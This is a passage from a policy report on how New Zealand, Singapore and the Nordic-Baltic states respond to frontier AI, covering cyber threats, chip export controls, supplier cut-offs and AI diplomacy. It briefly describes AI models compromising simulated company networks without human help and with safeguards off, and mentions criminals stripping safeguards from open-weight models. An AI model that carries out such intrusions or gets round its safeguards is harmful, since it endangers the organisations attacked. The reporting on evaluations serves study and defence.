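The other agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is part of the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB). It issued its first advice on frontier models in April, soon after Anthropic described what Mythos Preview could do. The NCSC's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* suggests questions for senior leaders, such as whether their organisation could cope with more frequent security updates and how it would get assurance from its suppliers.

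On 4 June the NCSC warned government agencies of a "vulnerability storm", in which AI makes old systems, known flaws and poor upkeep more dangerous. But it said agencies "do not need access" to the most advanced models to stay protected, because existing security practices are still the most effective defence. The NCSC adapted this advice, *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026), from an Australian advisory.

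On 23 June, the heads of the five countries' cyber agencies jointly warned that AI makes it easier to become an attacker and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. The NCSC's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) urges executives to put basic controls first and to give their security staff authority and money. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the agency heads' forecast: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Officials told Axios that the warning was urgent partly because Chinese and Japanese developers had caught up faster than the intelligence agencies expected.

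The leading judgement in the NCSC's September report, *Cyber Threat Report 2026* (2026), is that AI is rapidly changing cyber security for both attackers and defenders. The NCSC expects that by early 2027 malicious actors may have abilities that only the leading frontier models offer now. It again named China as the most persistent and capable state-backed threat, according to AsiaOne's *New Zealand says China is its most persistent state-backed cyber threat* (2026).

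The NCSC handled 369 incidents of potential national significance in the year to June 2026, up from 331 the year before. Four of them were "Highly Significant", as many as in the previous ten years combined. It handled another 179 between July and September 2026, according to its *Cyber security incidents hit highest level in two years* (2026). That is nearly half the previous full year's total.

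Catriona Robinson, who heads the centre, said that frontier AI was accelerating the threat. That may explain part of the rise, but the totals do not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. Changes in reporting could also have contributed. New Zealanders reported NZ$5.9 million in direct losses that quarter, or about NZ$24 million at an annual rate. The government estimates that cybercrime losses exceed NZ$1.6 billion a year, so people report only about 1.5% of their losses. If slightly more victims came forward, the reported figures would jump without any change in crime. The single reporting service planned in the cyber strategy would have that effect.

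### The evidence from simulated networks

Better evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which builds imitation company networks and tests how far a model can break into them without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network. By December, the institute had reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every run they completed. The institute had hardened that network and not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

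The conditions favoured the attacker. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. It is hard to tell how much the error helped. The undefended network and disabled safeguards may be more realistic for New Zealand than they seem.

A bank that monitors its systems around the clock might notice an intruder and cut off the attack. Schools and medical clinics often have nobody watching, so a test without defenders is fairly close to their actual conditions. Reported incidents in education and training rose from 13 to 43 between the second and third quarters of 2026.

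A criminal who uses a commercial model will run into refusals, but can strip the safeguards from an open-weight one. The institute estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Adding that delay to September 2026 gives January to April 2027, about when the NCSC expects attackers to have today's frontier abilities. The centre's forecast therefore seems reasonable, though the delay could grow if developers stop publishing the weights of their strongest models.

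### What this means for a small defender

At $168 an attempt, trying to break into a thousand organisations would cost $168,000. Real attacks may well cost more than simulated ones, but even at ten times the price, a criminal group could afford to try many targets that were once not worth an expert's time, a category that includes most New Zealand organisations.

New Zealand companies get some help from abroad. When Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw in a widely used product, a company in Dunedin can install the repair on the same day as one in Denver. Large foreign developers also have early access to the strongest AI models, and New Zealand benefits when they find flaws. But the Dunedin company still needs someone to install the repair, and to do it faster than before.

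Software made for New Zealand is harder to protect. Foreign companies have little reason to check a local patient portal or a council's payment system, so the people who run it must find the flaws themselves. In April the NCSC suggested that software developers consider using frontier models to review their code, but in June it advised that agencies do not need the most advanced models. The two pieces of advice are somewhat at odds, though they may both be right if ordinary models find most of the flaws that matter.

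Insurance Business' *Months, not years away* cites a February 2026 government discussion document in which four out of five experts from private companies said their employers had not got the security basics right for operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. About 120 countries regulate critical infrastructure in some form, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, while New Zealand was still discussing its own rules. The department also cites a 2023 economic model that put the potential cost of a cyberattack on Auckland's electricity system at 1.4% of GDP.

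Insurance may not cover the damage. Tim Johnson, a partner at the law firm Browne Jacobson, told the same publication that many cyber policies define a hacker as a person, so some might not pay out after an attack by an AI system. Robinson told organisations that the government "cannot protect every organisation from every cyber threat".

### An economic strategy built on adoption

New Zealand published its AI strategy, "Investing with Confidence", in July 2025, before any of these warnings. It focuses mainly on the risk that New Zealand will adopt AI too slowly. The minister responsible, Shane Reti, argued that AI would raise productivity and add billions of dollars to the economy. The government's headline figure, that generative AI could add NZ$76 billion by 2038, came from a 2024 report by Microsoft and the consultancy Accenture. The figure is a projection that assumes businesses take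 up AI widely, and both companies had an interest in a large number because they sell AI products or services.

The strategy takes a "light touch" approach. The government considered existing laws "technology-neutral" and therefore sufficient, and published 42 pages of voluntary guidance for businesses alongside the strategy. Soon afterwards, Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer at Victoria University of Wellington, argued in *NZ's new AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'* (2025) that the strategy removed barriers that hardly existed and offered companies no new money. He also pointed out that universities were cutting courses and staff while the government talked of building skills.

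Lensen's larger complaint was about harm within New Zealand. A bank or an employer could use a model whose reasoning nobody can trace to reject people because of something in their past. Systems trained on other populations could disadvantage Māori in health care or justice, but the strategy did not mention the Treaty of Waitangi, the founding agreement between Māori and the Crown. Lensen preferred the EU's approach, which bans a few uses, puts strict duties on risky ones and leaves most of the rest alone. The EU has since postponed its duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is little experience for New Zealand to learn from yet.

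Rules of this kind could protect a job applicant in Wellington but would do little about a criminal abroad. The strategy's supporters can also argue that a small market would gain little from demanding its own rules, because developers could ignore it. That argument is stronger against rules for foreign developers than against rules for New Zealand banks and hospitals, which have to obey local law.

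New Zealanders already rank high in both Microsoft's and Anthropic's figures on AI use, so the worry about slow adoption no longer seems to apply to individuals. Companies may still be slow, because reorganising a business around AI is different from using a chatbot. Trust is also low. New Zealand came third from last among 47 countries in one survey of trust in AI, and 66% of people in another said AI made them nervous. Tribe (2026), in *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, quotes Lensen calling this distrust "a good thing", because it could make New Zealanders more careful users.

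### Are the two assessments joined up?

The government has connected security and growth in general terms. Luxon said cyber security enables economic growth, and the NCSC works with the agencies carrying out the government's digital roadmap so that they consider security when they buy systems. Both policies are based on the assumption that people will use more digital technology and need to do so safely.

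New Zealand's economic and security assessments deal less clearly with dependence on foreign suppliers. If a power company follows the AI strategy and starts using an American model to schedule repairs, the economic assessment should cover the productivity gain and the security assessment should cover the risk of hacking. But both could leave out the risk that the US government cuts off access to the model, because that is neither an attack nor a failure to adopt AI. The more the adoption policy succeeds, the more harm losing access would do.

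New Zealand's Reserve Bank warned in May 2026 that heavy reliance on a handful of overseas AI providers increases both cyber threats and the risk of harm to borrowers, according to B2B News' *The gap is not theoretical anymore*. A month later, the United States withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The government may have made a fuller assessment in private. In *Mythos/Fable Revocation Response*, Marcus, a member of the public, used the Official Information Act to ask the GCSB for any analysis of how losing the two models affected New Zealand's defences, and for any document from before 12 June that identified the risk. By July the bureau had only acknowledged the request. Even a refusal might be informative, because Marcus also asked for a list of any documents the bureau withheld.

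The government could begin an assessment of both the gains and the risks without much difficulty. It already has estimates of the gains from AI and the losses from cybercrime, and a model of an attack on Auckland's power supply. It would still need to list the services that depend on a foreign AI model and estimate how long each could operate without it.

### Summits and declarations

New Zealand's AI diplomacy started slowly. It was the only Five Eyes member that did not sign the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU backed at the first AI safety summit in 2023. It joined the ministerial statement at Seoul in 2024 and the Paris statement in 2025. Australia and Canada also signed at Paris, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused, so membership in the alliance does not seem to have determined New Zealand's position.

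New Zealand was missing again in September 2026, when the leaders of Norway and Finland called for mandatory testing of frontier models and stronger international oversight. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists Australia, Canada and Singapore as supporters, but not New Zealand. The call remained open to other leaders, but New Zealand does not appear to have joined since.

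The reason is unclear. A general election was a few weeks away, and ministers may not have had time to consider it. They may also have thought that supporting mandatory testing would conflict with their light-touch policy at home. Loyalty to the Five Eyes is a weaker explanation, because two of the other four members had signed.

Lensen wants New Zealand to work with other middle powers, as the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed at Davos in 2026, and to set up an AI institute like Australia's. He doubts that summits have achieved much so far and admits that a global agreement to slow AI is hard to imagine at present. An institute would be useful even without such an agreement, because New Zealand could judge a model's safety for itself instead of relying on the developer or an ally.

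It is uncertain who will make these decisions. The final election count on 27 November left Luxon's coalition short of a majority and in need of support from the centrist Opportunity Party, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026). The next government could keep the 2025 strategy, although it predates both the Five Eyes warning and the June withdrawal.

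### How much shelter the Five Eyes gives

The alliance helps New Zealand understand threats. Its officials get warnings from countries that can see far more of the world's networks. They can adapt Australian advice within weeks, which saves a small agency a lot of work. The five countries have also jointly warned officials about fake recruiters who work for Chinese military intelligence, pay for reports on foreign policy and then press for secrets.

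Membership has also brought early offers of restricted models. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI began briefing Five Eyes governments, including New Zealand's, so that they could be vetted for access to its restricted cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Anthropic later announced that Five Eyes countries would get Mythos, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Cyber Daily. Anthropic's announcement also covered NATO and countries in the EU's cybersecurity agency, and OpenAI made an offer to Japanese banks, but most small states received no offer.

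These offers did not guarantee continued access. On 23 June Robinson said that her centre "is accessing frontier AI models", but she did not name them. The American order was then in force, so they are very unlikely to have included Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The centre may have been using an OpenAI model. If so, having two suppliers protected its access better than having an ally did.

Even the US National Security Agency, the largest intelligence agency in the alliance, reportedly lost access to Mythos in June, so New Zealand's loss of access is weak evidence of where it ranks among American allies. Defense One (2026) relayed an Economist report that the agency's red teams, which attack friendly systems to find weaknesses, had been using the model through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The way access returned is stronger evidence, because the first exemptions went to American organisations and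 their staff, and to no allied government.

In shelter theory's terms, the Five Eyes helps New Zealand most before a crisis, through intelligence and advice. It did not visibly help during the June withdrawal, when the United States, the ally providing the shelter, had itself cut off the models. New Zealand could ask for advance notice of future restrictions, or for an exemption for allied cyber agencies. The Five Eyes already has secure channels for making such a request, and the United States would give up little by agreeing, since the other four members' cyber agencies defend networks that it also relies on.

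The alliance's protection also limits New Zealand's choices. China is the country's largest trading partner and its most capable cyber adversary. New Zealand's intelligence service tells companies they can still do business in China if they manage the risks. But the government's ties to Washington would probably rule out using a Chinese model in its own agencies, even as a reserve, so it would have to store the weights of a model from elsewhere, such as France or Switzerland.

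## Singapore: a trading hub between the United States and China

Singapore has no mutual defence treaty with either the United States or China. American warships use its naval base, and the United States is its largest foreign investor, while China is its largest trading partner in goods. Singapore has long tried to stay useful to both countries without siding with either, and it is now taking the same approach to AI.

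### Exposed jobs and too few workers

Banks, law firms, shipping companies and the regional offices of multinationals employ a large share of Singapore's workers. The IMF estimated in 2024 that about 77% of all workers in the country were in occupations highly exposed to AI, and that AI was more likely to help than replace roughly half of that group. Singapore's trade is worth more than three times its GDP, so a change in what foreign companies buy quickly affects its economy.

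The government sees most of this exposure as an opportunity, because the country is short of workers. In June 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore's advantage lay in testing and refining AI applications in real conditions rather than building the largest models (The Online Citizen, *Wong positions Singapore as AI application hub as global order fractures*, 2026). The February budget took the same approach. *Singapore launches national AI programs, new council to drive sector-wide deployment* (Galvez, 2026) lists programmes for manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare. Wong chairs the new National AI Council. The Singapore government's *NAIS update*, the current version of the national AI strategy, describes the council as a further boost to this work.

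Singapore's public spending on AI is modest by the industry's standards. RSIS puts investment in the national strategy at over S$1 billion (about US$785 million), enough to pay for one or two leading training runs at 2025 prices. Amazon's cloud business alone plans to invest another S$12 billion in Singapore by 2028. The government has concentrated on people and aims to triple the number of AI specialists to 15,000.

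Ministers expect some workers to lose out. HCAMag's *Singapore pledges support to workers hit by AI disruption* reports that Wong promised in his 2026 National Day speech not to "leave affected workers to fend for themselves". Singapore had long avoided unemployment benefits, but since April 2025 the government has paid up to S$6,000 over six months to people who lose their jobs involuntarily. This is close to what Katzenstein's theory predicts, since Singapore is admitting foreign technology and compensating the workers it hurts. But the scheme covers only people who earned S$5,000 a month or less, which excludes many of the professionals whose work is most exposed to AI.

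Singapore's very high rate of AI use may also overstate the economic gains from AI so far. Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, reports that the digital minister, Josephine Teo, acknowledged a gap between the productivity people feel from using AI themselves and the way their employers use it. She hoped that AI companies opening offices in the city would help close it.

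### Little room for data centres

RSIS counts over 70 data centres in Singapore and more than 25 undersea cables. The country is smaller than New York City and generates nearly all its electricity from imported natural gas. Data centres used about 7% of the country's electricity in 2020. The government stopped approving new ones in 2019 and resumed selectively in 2022.

In 2024 Singapore planned to add at least 300 megawatts of data-centre capacity to the roughly 1,400 megawatts it already had. A single one-gigawatt site of the kind American developers now build would need about 70% as much power as all of those existing data centres combined. Singapore could therefore run finished models for its region, but a frontier model could hardly be trained there.

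The shortage gives the government a say in who builds data centres. In 2023 it awarded the first 80 megawatts or so of capacity to four bidders: the American companies Equinix and Microsoft, China's GDS, and a partnership between Australia's AirTrunk and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

Companies that need more space often build just across the border, in Malaysia or Indonesia. The American chip rule of November 2026 made that less attractive, because it requires licences for those two countries as well.

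### Chips that are billed to Singapore but never arrive

Nvidia attributed 22% of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips were used there, according to 2025 figures in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). A multinational can order and pay for chips through its Singapore office and have them delivered straight to a data centre in another country. Wong said the vast majority of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country.

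This is an innocent explanation for most of the gap. But Singapore's customs officers cannot inspect goods that never enter the country, and Singapore's reputation still suffers if those goods end up in China. The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that the company allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

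Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies in February 2025, and American export officials inspected Megaspeed's premises that June. But Ng reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Department of Justice and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving the American server maker Super Micro.

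After the United States announced its licence rule on 16 November 2026, Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act firmly against companies that used Singapore to get around them. He also said that American officials could check how companies there use the chips. This position lets Singapore say that it applies only its own law while giving the United States much of what it wants.

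According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement applies to transfers within Singapore as well as imports, so one local company may need American permission to sell its chips to another.

### What the government fears from AI

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, set out three dangers at the UN in September 2026: humans losing control of autonomous systems, rogue actors using AI to build biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and widespread political and economic disruption. He thought it was "too late to call for a halt" because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he suggested a broad treaty, like the one on climate change, and perhaps a new institution to set technical standards.

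These worries are broader than those New Zealand's intelligence service expressed in its 2026 assessment. Singapore also has an economic policy of rapid AI adoption, and Balakrishnan tried to reconcile the worries with that policy by comparing AI to a fast car, which needs good brakes as well as a powerful engine. The comparison works for a country that can refuse to use an unsafe model at home, but less well for loss of control, because the power to restrain a frontier model lies mostly with its developer and the producer state.

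The government also worries about losing its supplies. In May 2026, before the United States withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Wong told a business forum, "We have to diversify, de-risk, and build resilience into our systems." He recommended doing so through trusted partners such as New Zealand, according to The Star's *New Zealand and Singapore can collaborate more on AI* (2026). New Zealand is a good partner for food and other essentials, but it depends on the same American models as Singapore does.

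Singapore publishes a good deal about cyber threats but little about who is behind them. In July 2025 the national security minister, K. Shanmugam, disclosed that a group called UNC3886 was attacking critical infrastructure. In February 2026 the Cyber Security Agency added that the group had targeted all four major telecoms operators. Researchers at Mandiant, which Google owns, link UNC3886 to China. Singapore named the group but no country, whereas New Zealand openly names China. The Chinese embassy still objected to press reports linking the group to China.

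The government probably preserves a working relationship with China by not mentioning it in its statement, but companies then have to find out from American researchers whether they face criminals or a foreign state. Knowing this would help them decide how much to spend on security.

### Convening small states and rival scientists

Singapore's influence on AI rules starts with the Forum of Small States, which it chairs. The Forum has no common ideology, so members can discuss a problem without first agreeing on a position. In October 2022, for the Forum's thirtieth anniversary, Singapore added Digital FOSS, a digital branch for officials who work on technology policy. IMDA's *Digital Forum of Small States (Digital FOSS)* records a closed meeting in May 2024 at which members backed a guide to AI for small states. They also agreed that the UN's Global Digital Compact, then under negotiation,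 should address their shared difficulties.

The branch also runs one-week courses, one for senior officials and UN ambassadors and another for mid-level officials. More than 25 countries had taken part by September 2024. These courses may be more useful than a declaration to a ministry with two or three people working on technology, because its staff learn how other governments handle the same problem and whom to call.

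Singapore offers these governments, and companies everywhere, free tools for testing AI. AI Verify is open-source software for conventional AI systems. It combines technical tests of a system with checks on how the company manages it, such as whether someone is accountable for the system's decisions. A second toolkit, Project Moonshot, tests generative AI. It runs standard sets of questions and helps testers who deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

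A bank could use these tools to check whether its customer chatbot gives biased or false answers. They are much less useful for judging whether a frontier model could attack a power grid, because that requires specialist evaluators, a lot of compute and the developer's co-operation. Singapore has started to seek that co-operation directly. In October 2026 Anthropic opened an office there and agreed to hold technical exchanges with the country's AI safety and security institutions.

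Singapore has also brought together scientists from rival countries. In April 2025 it hosted a conference that produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published the following month. IMDA officials write in *Strengthening global AI safety* that the consensus reflects the priorities of over 100 experts from 11 countries. The experts included researchers from American and Chinese universities and from leading American developers.

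The Consensus divides safety research into assessing risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and controlling systems after release. It argues for co-operation because some safety research helps everyone and gives no rival much of an advantage. An American and a Chinese developer could both use a better test for whether a model is deceiving its evaluators, just as two competing airlines both gain from knowing why an aircraft crashed.

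The argument is weaker where safety and capability overlap, because a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product or weapon. The Consensus binds no government or company, but it got American and Chinese researchers to agree on a detailed list of problems when their governments agreed on very little about AI.

### What the Playbook covers

Singapore compiled the *AI Playbook for Small States* with Rwanda and launched it at the UN on 22 September 2024. Each of its four chapters pairs general advice with examples from members.

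| Chapter | Main subjects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Laying key building blocks | Training, compute, data, environmental costs | Estonia trains a tenth of its public employees each year |
| Driving AI development and use | Priority industries, small companies, public services | Mauritius uses drones to monitor sugar cane |
| Fostering a trusted environment | Risk frameworks, testing tools, existing laws, digital literacy | Malta teaches AI ethics in schools |
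| Forging global partnerships and cooperation | Shared training, a joint voice on international rules | Slovakia presided over the adoption of the OECD's AI principles |

The Playbook is mainly a guide to adoption. It lists hallucination, bias, toxic output, misinformation and cyberattacks as risks, but mentions cyberattacks only in passing. Safety and alignment research appears only as one item in a description of Singapore's framework for generative AI. The Playbook does not cover autonomous weapons, although Singapore had warned other small states about them at the UN a year earlier.

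It also offers little guidance on what to do if a foreign supplier cuts off access. IMDA advises governments to consider their own data centres for uses such as national security and to rent cloud services, which it describes as flexible and cost-effective, for less sensitive work. That advice was reasonable on cost, but renting does not remove the risk of a cut-off. The closest example is from Finland, where officials tested AI for drafting laws and used only Finnish models, partly to strengthen the country's strategic autonomy.

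The gaps are understandable. IMDA built the Playbook around members' requests, which were mainly for help with adoption. A country with one doctor for every 10,000 people, as Rwanda had, may reasonably put a triage chatbot ahead of the risk of losing control of a frontier model. Contributors as different as Denmark and Libya were also unlikely to agree on a firm position on weapons or dependence on the United States. IMDA intended to update the Playbook regularly, and the events of 2026 would justify a fifth chapter on security and access.

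### The theory of brokerage

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) offers a theory of why this kind of diplomacy might bring influence. It starts from the fact that nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers. Methods for explaining an answer afterwards sometimes contradict each other. Companies also keep their models secret for commercial reasons, and governments increasingly treat the details as matters of national security.

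Regulators therefore check procedures instead, such as who tested a model and who is responsible if it fails. Tran compares this to medicine, where regulators approve drugs based on trials even if nobody fully understands how the drugs work. Whoever runs procedures that others trust then gains influence. Because the United States and China cannot verify each other's claims about AI, a capable country with ties to both could certify systems or translate between the two sets of rules.

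Tran calls such countries "technological swing states" and describes three strategies:

- **Delay and hedging.** South Korea put off choosing a side. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, but its factories rely on American equipment. It obtained American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese plants, which gave both companies time to adjust.
- **Selective alignment.** Singapore picks different partners for different tasks. It can work with Washington on one issue and Beijing on another, and adopt standards from both without a general commitment to either.
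- **Normative intermediation.** India tries to change what the debate is about. As host of the G20 in 2023, it moved discussion of AI away from security and precaution and towards development and inclusion.

The strategies differ partly because the countries have different assets. A chip factory costs billions and cannot move, so South Korea loses a lot if it chooses wrongly. Singapore's strengths are data rules, cybersecurity and standards, which Tran considers easier to adapt. On this view, Singapore should be freer to manoeuvre than South Korea and have less to fear from being trapped on one side.

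### How well the theory fits Singapore's decisions

| Date | Decision | Whom it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Shares scarce data centre capacity between American and Chinese companies | Both |
| May 2025 | Publishes the Singapore Consensus | Both |
| July 2025 | Names a hacking group but not China | China |
| December 2025 | Signs the US-led Pax Silica declaration on technology supply chains | United States |
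| September 2026 | Signs the Norwegian-Finnish call for control of frontier AI | Neither |
| November 2026 | Offers to help American officials check chip use | United States |

These decisions look like selective alignment, but almost any mixture of decisions would. Tran also makes the stronger claim that the strategy gives Singapore influence, and the evidence for that is mixed.

In 2023 IMDA and the American standards agency, NIST, published a comparison of AI Verify with NIST's framework for managing AI risk, so that a company could use the same work to meet both. This is the kind of translation Tran describes, but a similar comparison with Chinese rules would be better evidence that Singapore acts as a broker between the two powers. Tran also credits Singapore with a leading role at the 2023 Bletchley summit. That seems generous, since Lee Hsien Loong, the prime minister at the time,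 joined the leaders' session by video, according to EDB's *Better global understanding, cooperation needed for safe, ethical AI development* (2023).

The Norwegian-Finnish call shows the reach and limits of this diplomacy. Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country among the first signatories listed by Finland's president, and neither the United States nor China signed. When the signatories met online on 28 October, Wong proposed a pilot scheme for reporting serious AI incidents, modelled on incident reporting in aviation. Interested countries would agree on categories of incident, test a secure way to exchange reports, and only then consider a wider system.

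AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although users also see failures and near misses. The incident-reporting pilot he proposed is promising for dependent states, because heavy users such as Singapore have their own information to contribute and can start without anyone's permission. Failures inside a developer's own systems would still go unreported unless the developer took part.

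The chip dispute was a harder test of the theory, which fared badly. American officials could not tell where Nvidia's chips had gone. A trusted intermediary should be valuable in that sort of uncertainty, and Singapore had courts, customs controls and a long record of co-operation to offer. But the United States put it on the November list of five countries, even though Singapore had joined Pax Silica eleven months earlier.

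South Korea was not on the list, and the 2025 Diffusion Rule had placed it in the top tier and Singapore in the middle one. If Singapore's flexible assets gave it more freedom to act, one would expect the opposite. South Korea's status as a treaty ally may explain the difference, but it also makes memory chips that American AI companies cannot easily buy elsewhere, and these are harder for a government to do without than another country's certificates.

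The theory is about AI rules more than trade in hardware, and Tran does not claim that a central position leads directly to influence. The theory may still hold for testing standards. But Singapore relies on American chips to host other people's AI, so it can be a broker in software and still be vulnerable because of its hardware.

### Pressure from both sides

The main objection to brokerage is that it lasts only as long as both powers tolerate it. The United States has been growing less tolerant since before the Megaspeed affair. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS, added companies in Singapore to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations. In *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, Chen (2026) argues that Washington is increasingly willing to act alone to protect its interests in high-end chips, even when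 this harms its partners.

The November rule's limits on supplying computing power to Chinese companies also make it harder for one data centre to serve both American and Chinese companies. Singapore can still host Alibaba and Microsoft, but the US government can restrict what Alibaba runs there.

Chinese pressure over AI is less visible. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore, so the move did not put the company beyond Beijing's reach. An older precedent outside AI dates from November 2016, when Hong Kong customs seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles returning from exercises in Taiwan and held them for about two months. Many observers took this as a warning from Beijing about Singapore's military ties with Taiwan.

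Neither power has yet forced Singapore to choose between them. American AI companies continue to expand there, and OpenAI opened an applied AI lab in May 2026. The day after Washington announced the chip rule, Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, a meeting few small states could have got so quickly. They agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued "trusted access".

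Kessler may not be able to settle the matter alone. According to his agency's announcement, BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so Singapore may have to persuade them as well. The first licence decisions will be more informative than the talks. Singapore's reputation will have helped if Washington approves chips for data centres that Singaporean companies own. If only American-owned sites can expand, Singapore will keep the data centres but lose much of its freedom to decide whom they serve.

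## Norway, Finland and Estonia: states near Russia that call for control of frontier AI

Norway, Finland and Estonia all border Russia and, unlike Singapore, have chosen a side by joining NATO. They want AI to strengthen their small armies, and they depend on American companies for much of it. In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, an appeal for testing and international oversight. Estonia was among the first countries to sign it.

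### Small armies and the lessons of Ukraine

Finland can mobilise about 280,000 soldiers to defend its 1,340-kilometre border with Russia, and Estonia can mobilise a little over 40,000 to defend about 300 kilometres. Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long, but Russia keeps its Northern Fleet just beyond it. Russia authorised an active force of 1.5 million in 2024. None of the three countries can match that number, so they gain a lot from machines that let one soldier do the work of several.

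In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and an ordinary drone that loses the link usually misses. Engineers have therefore added small image-recognition models to some drones. The pilot picks out a vehicle while the link still works, and the drone then follows it without the pilot's help over the last few hundred metres. Russia is learning from the same war and has a much larger arms industry than its neighbours, so they cannot count on staying ahead.

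Drones can cost far more to shoot down than to build. When Russian drones crossed into Poland in September 2025, NATO fighter jets shot some of them down with missiles that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. The drones probably cost about $10,000 each. Several companies in the region are trying to build a cheap interceptor that steers itself, which would remove most of this cost disadvantage.

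Estonia has no fighter jets or bombers of its own. In 2023 it ordered long-range loitering munitions, which are armed drones that can circle an area before diving at a target, from Israel Aerospace Industries. They let Estonia strike well behind a front line, but they also make it depend on one more supplier for parts and software.

Russian cyber operations are already a routine problem. In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, and released about 500 litres of water a second for four hours. Nobody was hurt. Norway's domestic intelligence service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. They apparently got in through a weak password, so they had little need for a frontier model. AI would be more useful for finding thousands of such controls and trying to get into them. Tauno Otto, an engineering professor quoted in TalTech's *AI at the gates* (2025), told Estonian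 industrial companies to expect an attack sooner or later. By his figures, 26% of cyberattacks worldwide target industry.

Influence operations are harder to assess. Language models have removed much of the protection that the Estonian and Finnish languages once gave against Russian propaganda. But roughly a quarter of Estonia's people speak Russian as their first language, and Moscow could always address them directly, so AI probably increases exposure to Russian propaganda more in Finland than in Estonia.

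### Which military systems a supplier can switch off

*What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) gives two examples of foreign companies withholding a service in wartime. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack Russian ships lost their connection because Elon Musk had decided not to activate Starlink, his satellite internet service, in that area. In 2026, the imaging company Planet Labs withheld satellite pictures of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request. A defence ministry that relies on a foreign supplier therefore has to consider both the supplier and the supplier's government.

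How much a supplier can stop depends on where the software runs.

| System | Where the AI or software runs | What the supplier can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a target by itself | On the drone | New drones, chips and updates |
| Modern fighter jet | On the aircraft | Updates, spare parts and permission to add weapons |
| Software that combines intelligence and suggests targets | In a data centre | The service, or its best version, if the supplier or its partner runs the data centre |
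| Satellite internet and images | On the supplier's satellites and servers | Coverage of a particular area |

The drone is the safest of these during a war because its model needs no connection, so nobody can withdraw it remotely. Frontier models are most useful in the third row, where suddenly losing them would also do the most damage. NATO bought such a system in 2025, the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir, for its military headquarters. Norway, Finland and Estonia would rely on that headquarters in a war with Russia even if their own forces never bought an American model.

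Dependence on American military software is older than frontier AI. Norway has 52 F-35 fighters and Finland has ordered 64, and both countries need American software updates to keep the jets effective. Gupta compares this kind of dependence to India's reliance on France for its Rafale jets. France kept the source code for the radar and mission computer, so India needs French permission to fit its own weapons to the aircraft. Norway and Finland accepted similar limits because they got a better aircraft than they could build and a closer tie to the ally they would need most.

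Gupta is more worried about a "soft kill switch", in which the supplier slows a model down, makes it less accurate or swaps it for an older version without telling the customer. This is technically easy with a hosted model and hard to prove. But Gupta's examples are outright refusals, and none involves an American company secretly degrading a service for an ally. A defence ministry could reduce the risk by running the same test questions every day and watching for changes.

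Gupta recommends contracts that forbid suppliers to withdraw a service during a conflict and require them to disclose changes to a model. Such a contract would help if a company itself decided to withdraw the service, but it would not stop a government order like the one in June 2026. Estonia is also too small a customer to get these terms alone. The Nordic and Baltic states would have a better chance if they bought jointly.

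Norway has started to look for partners. Its Defence Centre for Data and AI and a British military taskforce will explore ways to develop, test and use AI-enabled defence systems together, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two governments also plan to share methods for testing advanced models. The agreement creates no legal obligations, and British users also lost Fable in June, so the partnership gives Norway expertise more than secure access.

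### What the governments' own assessments conclude

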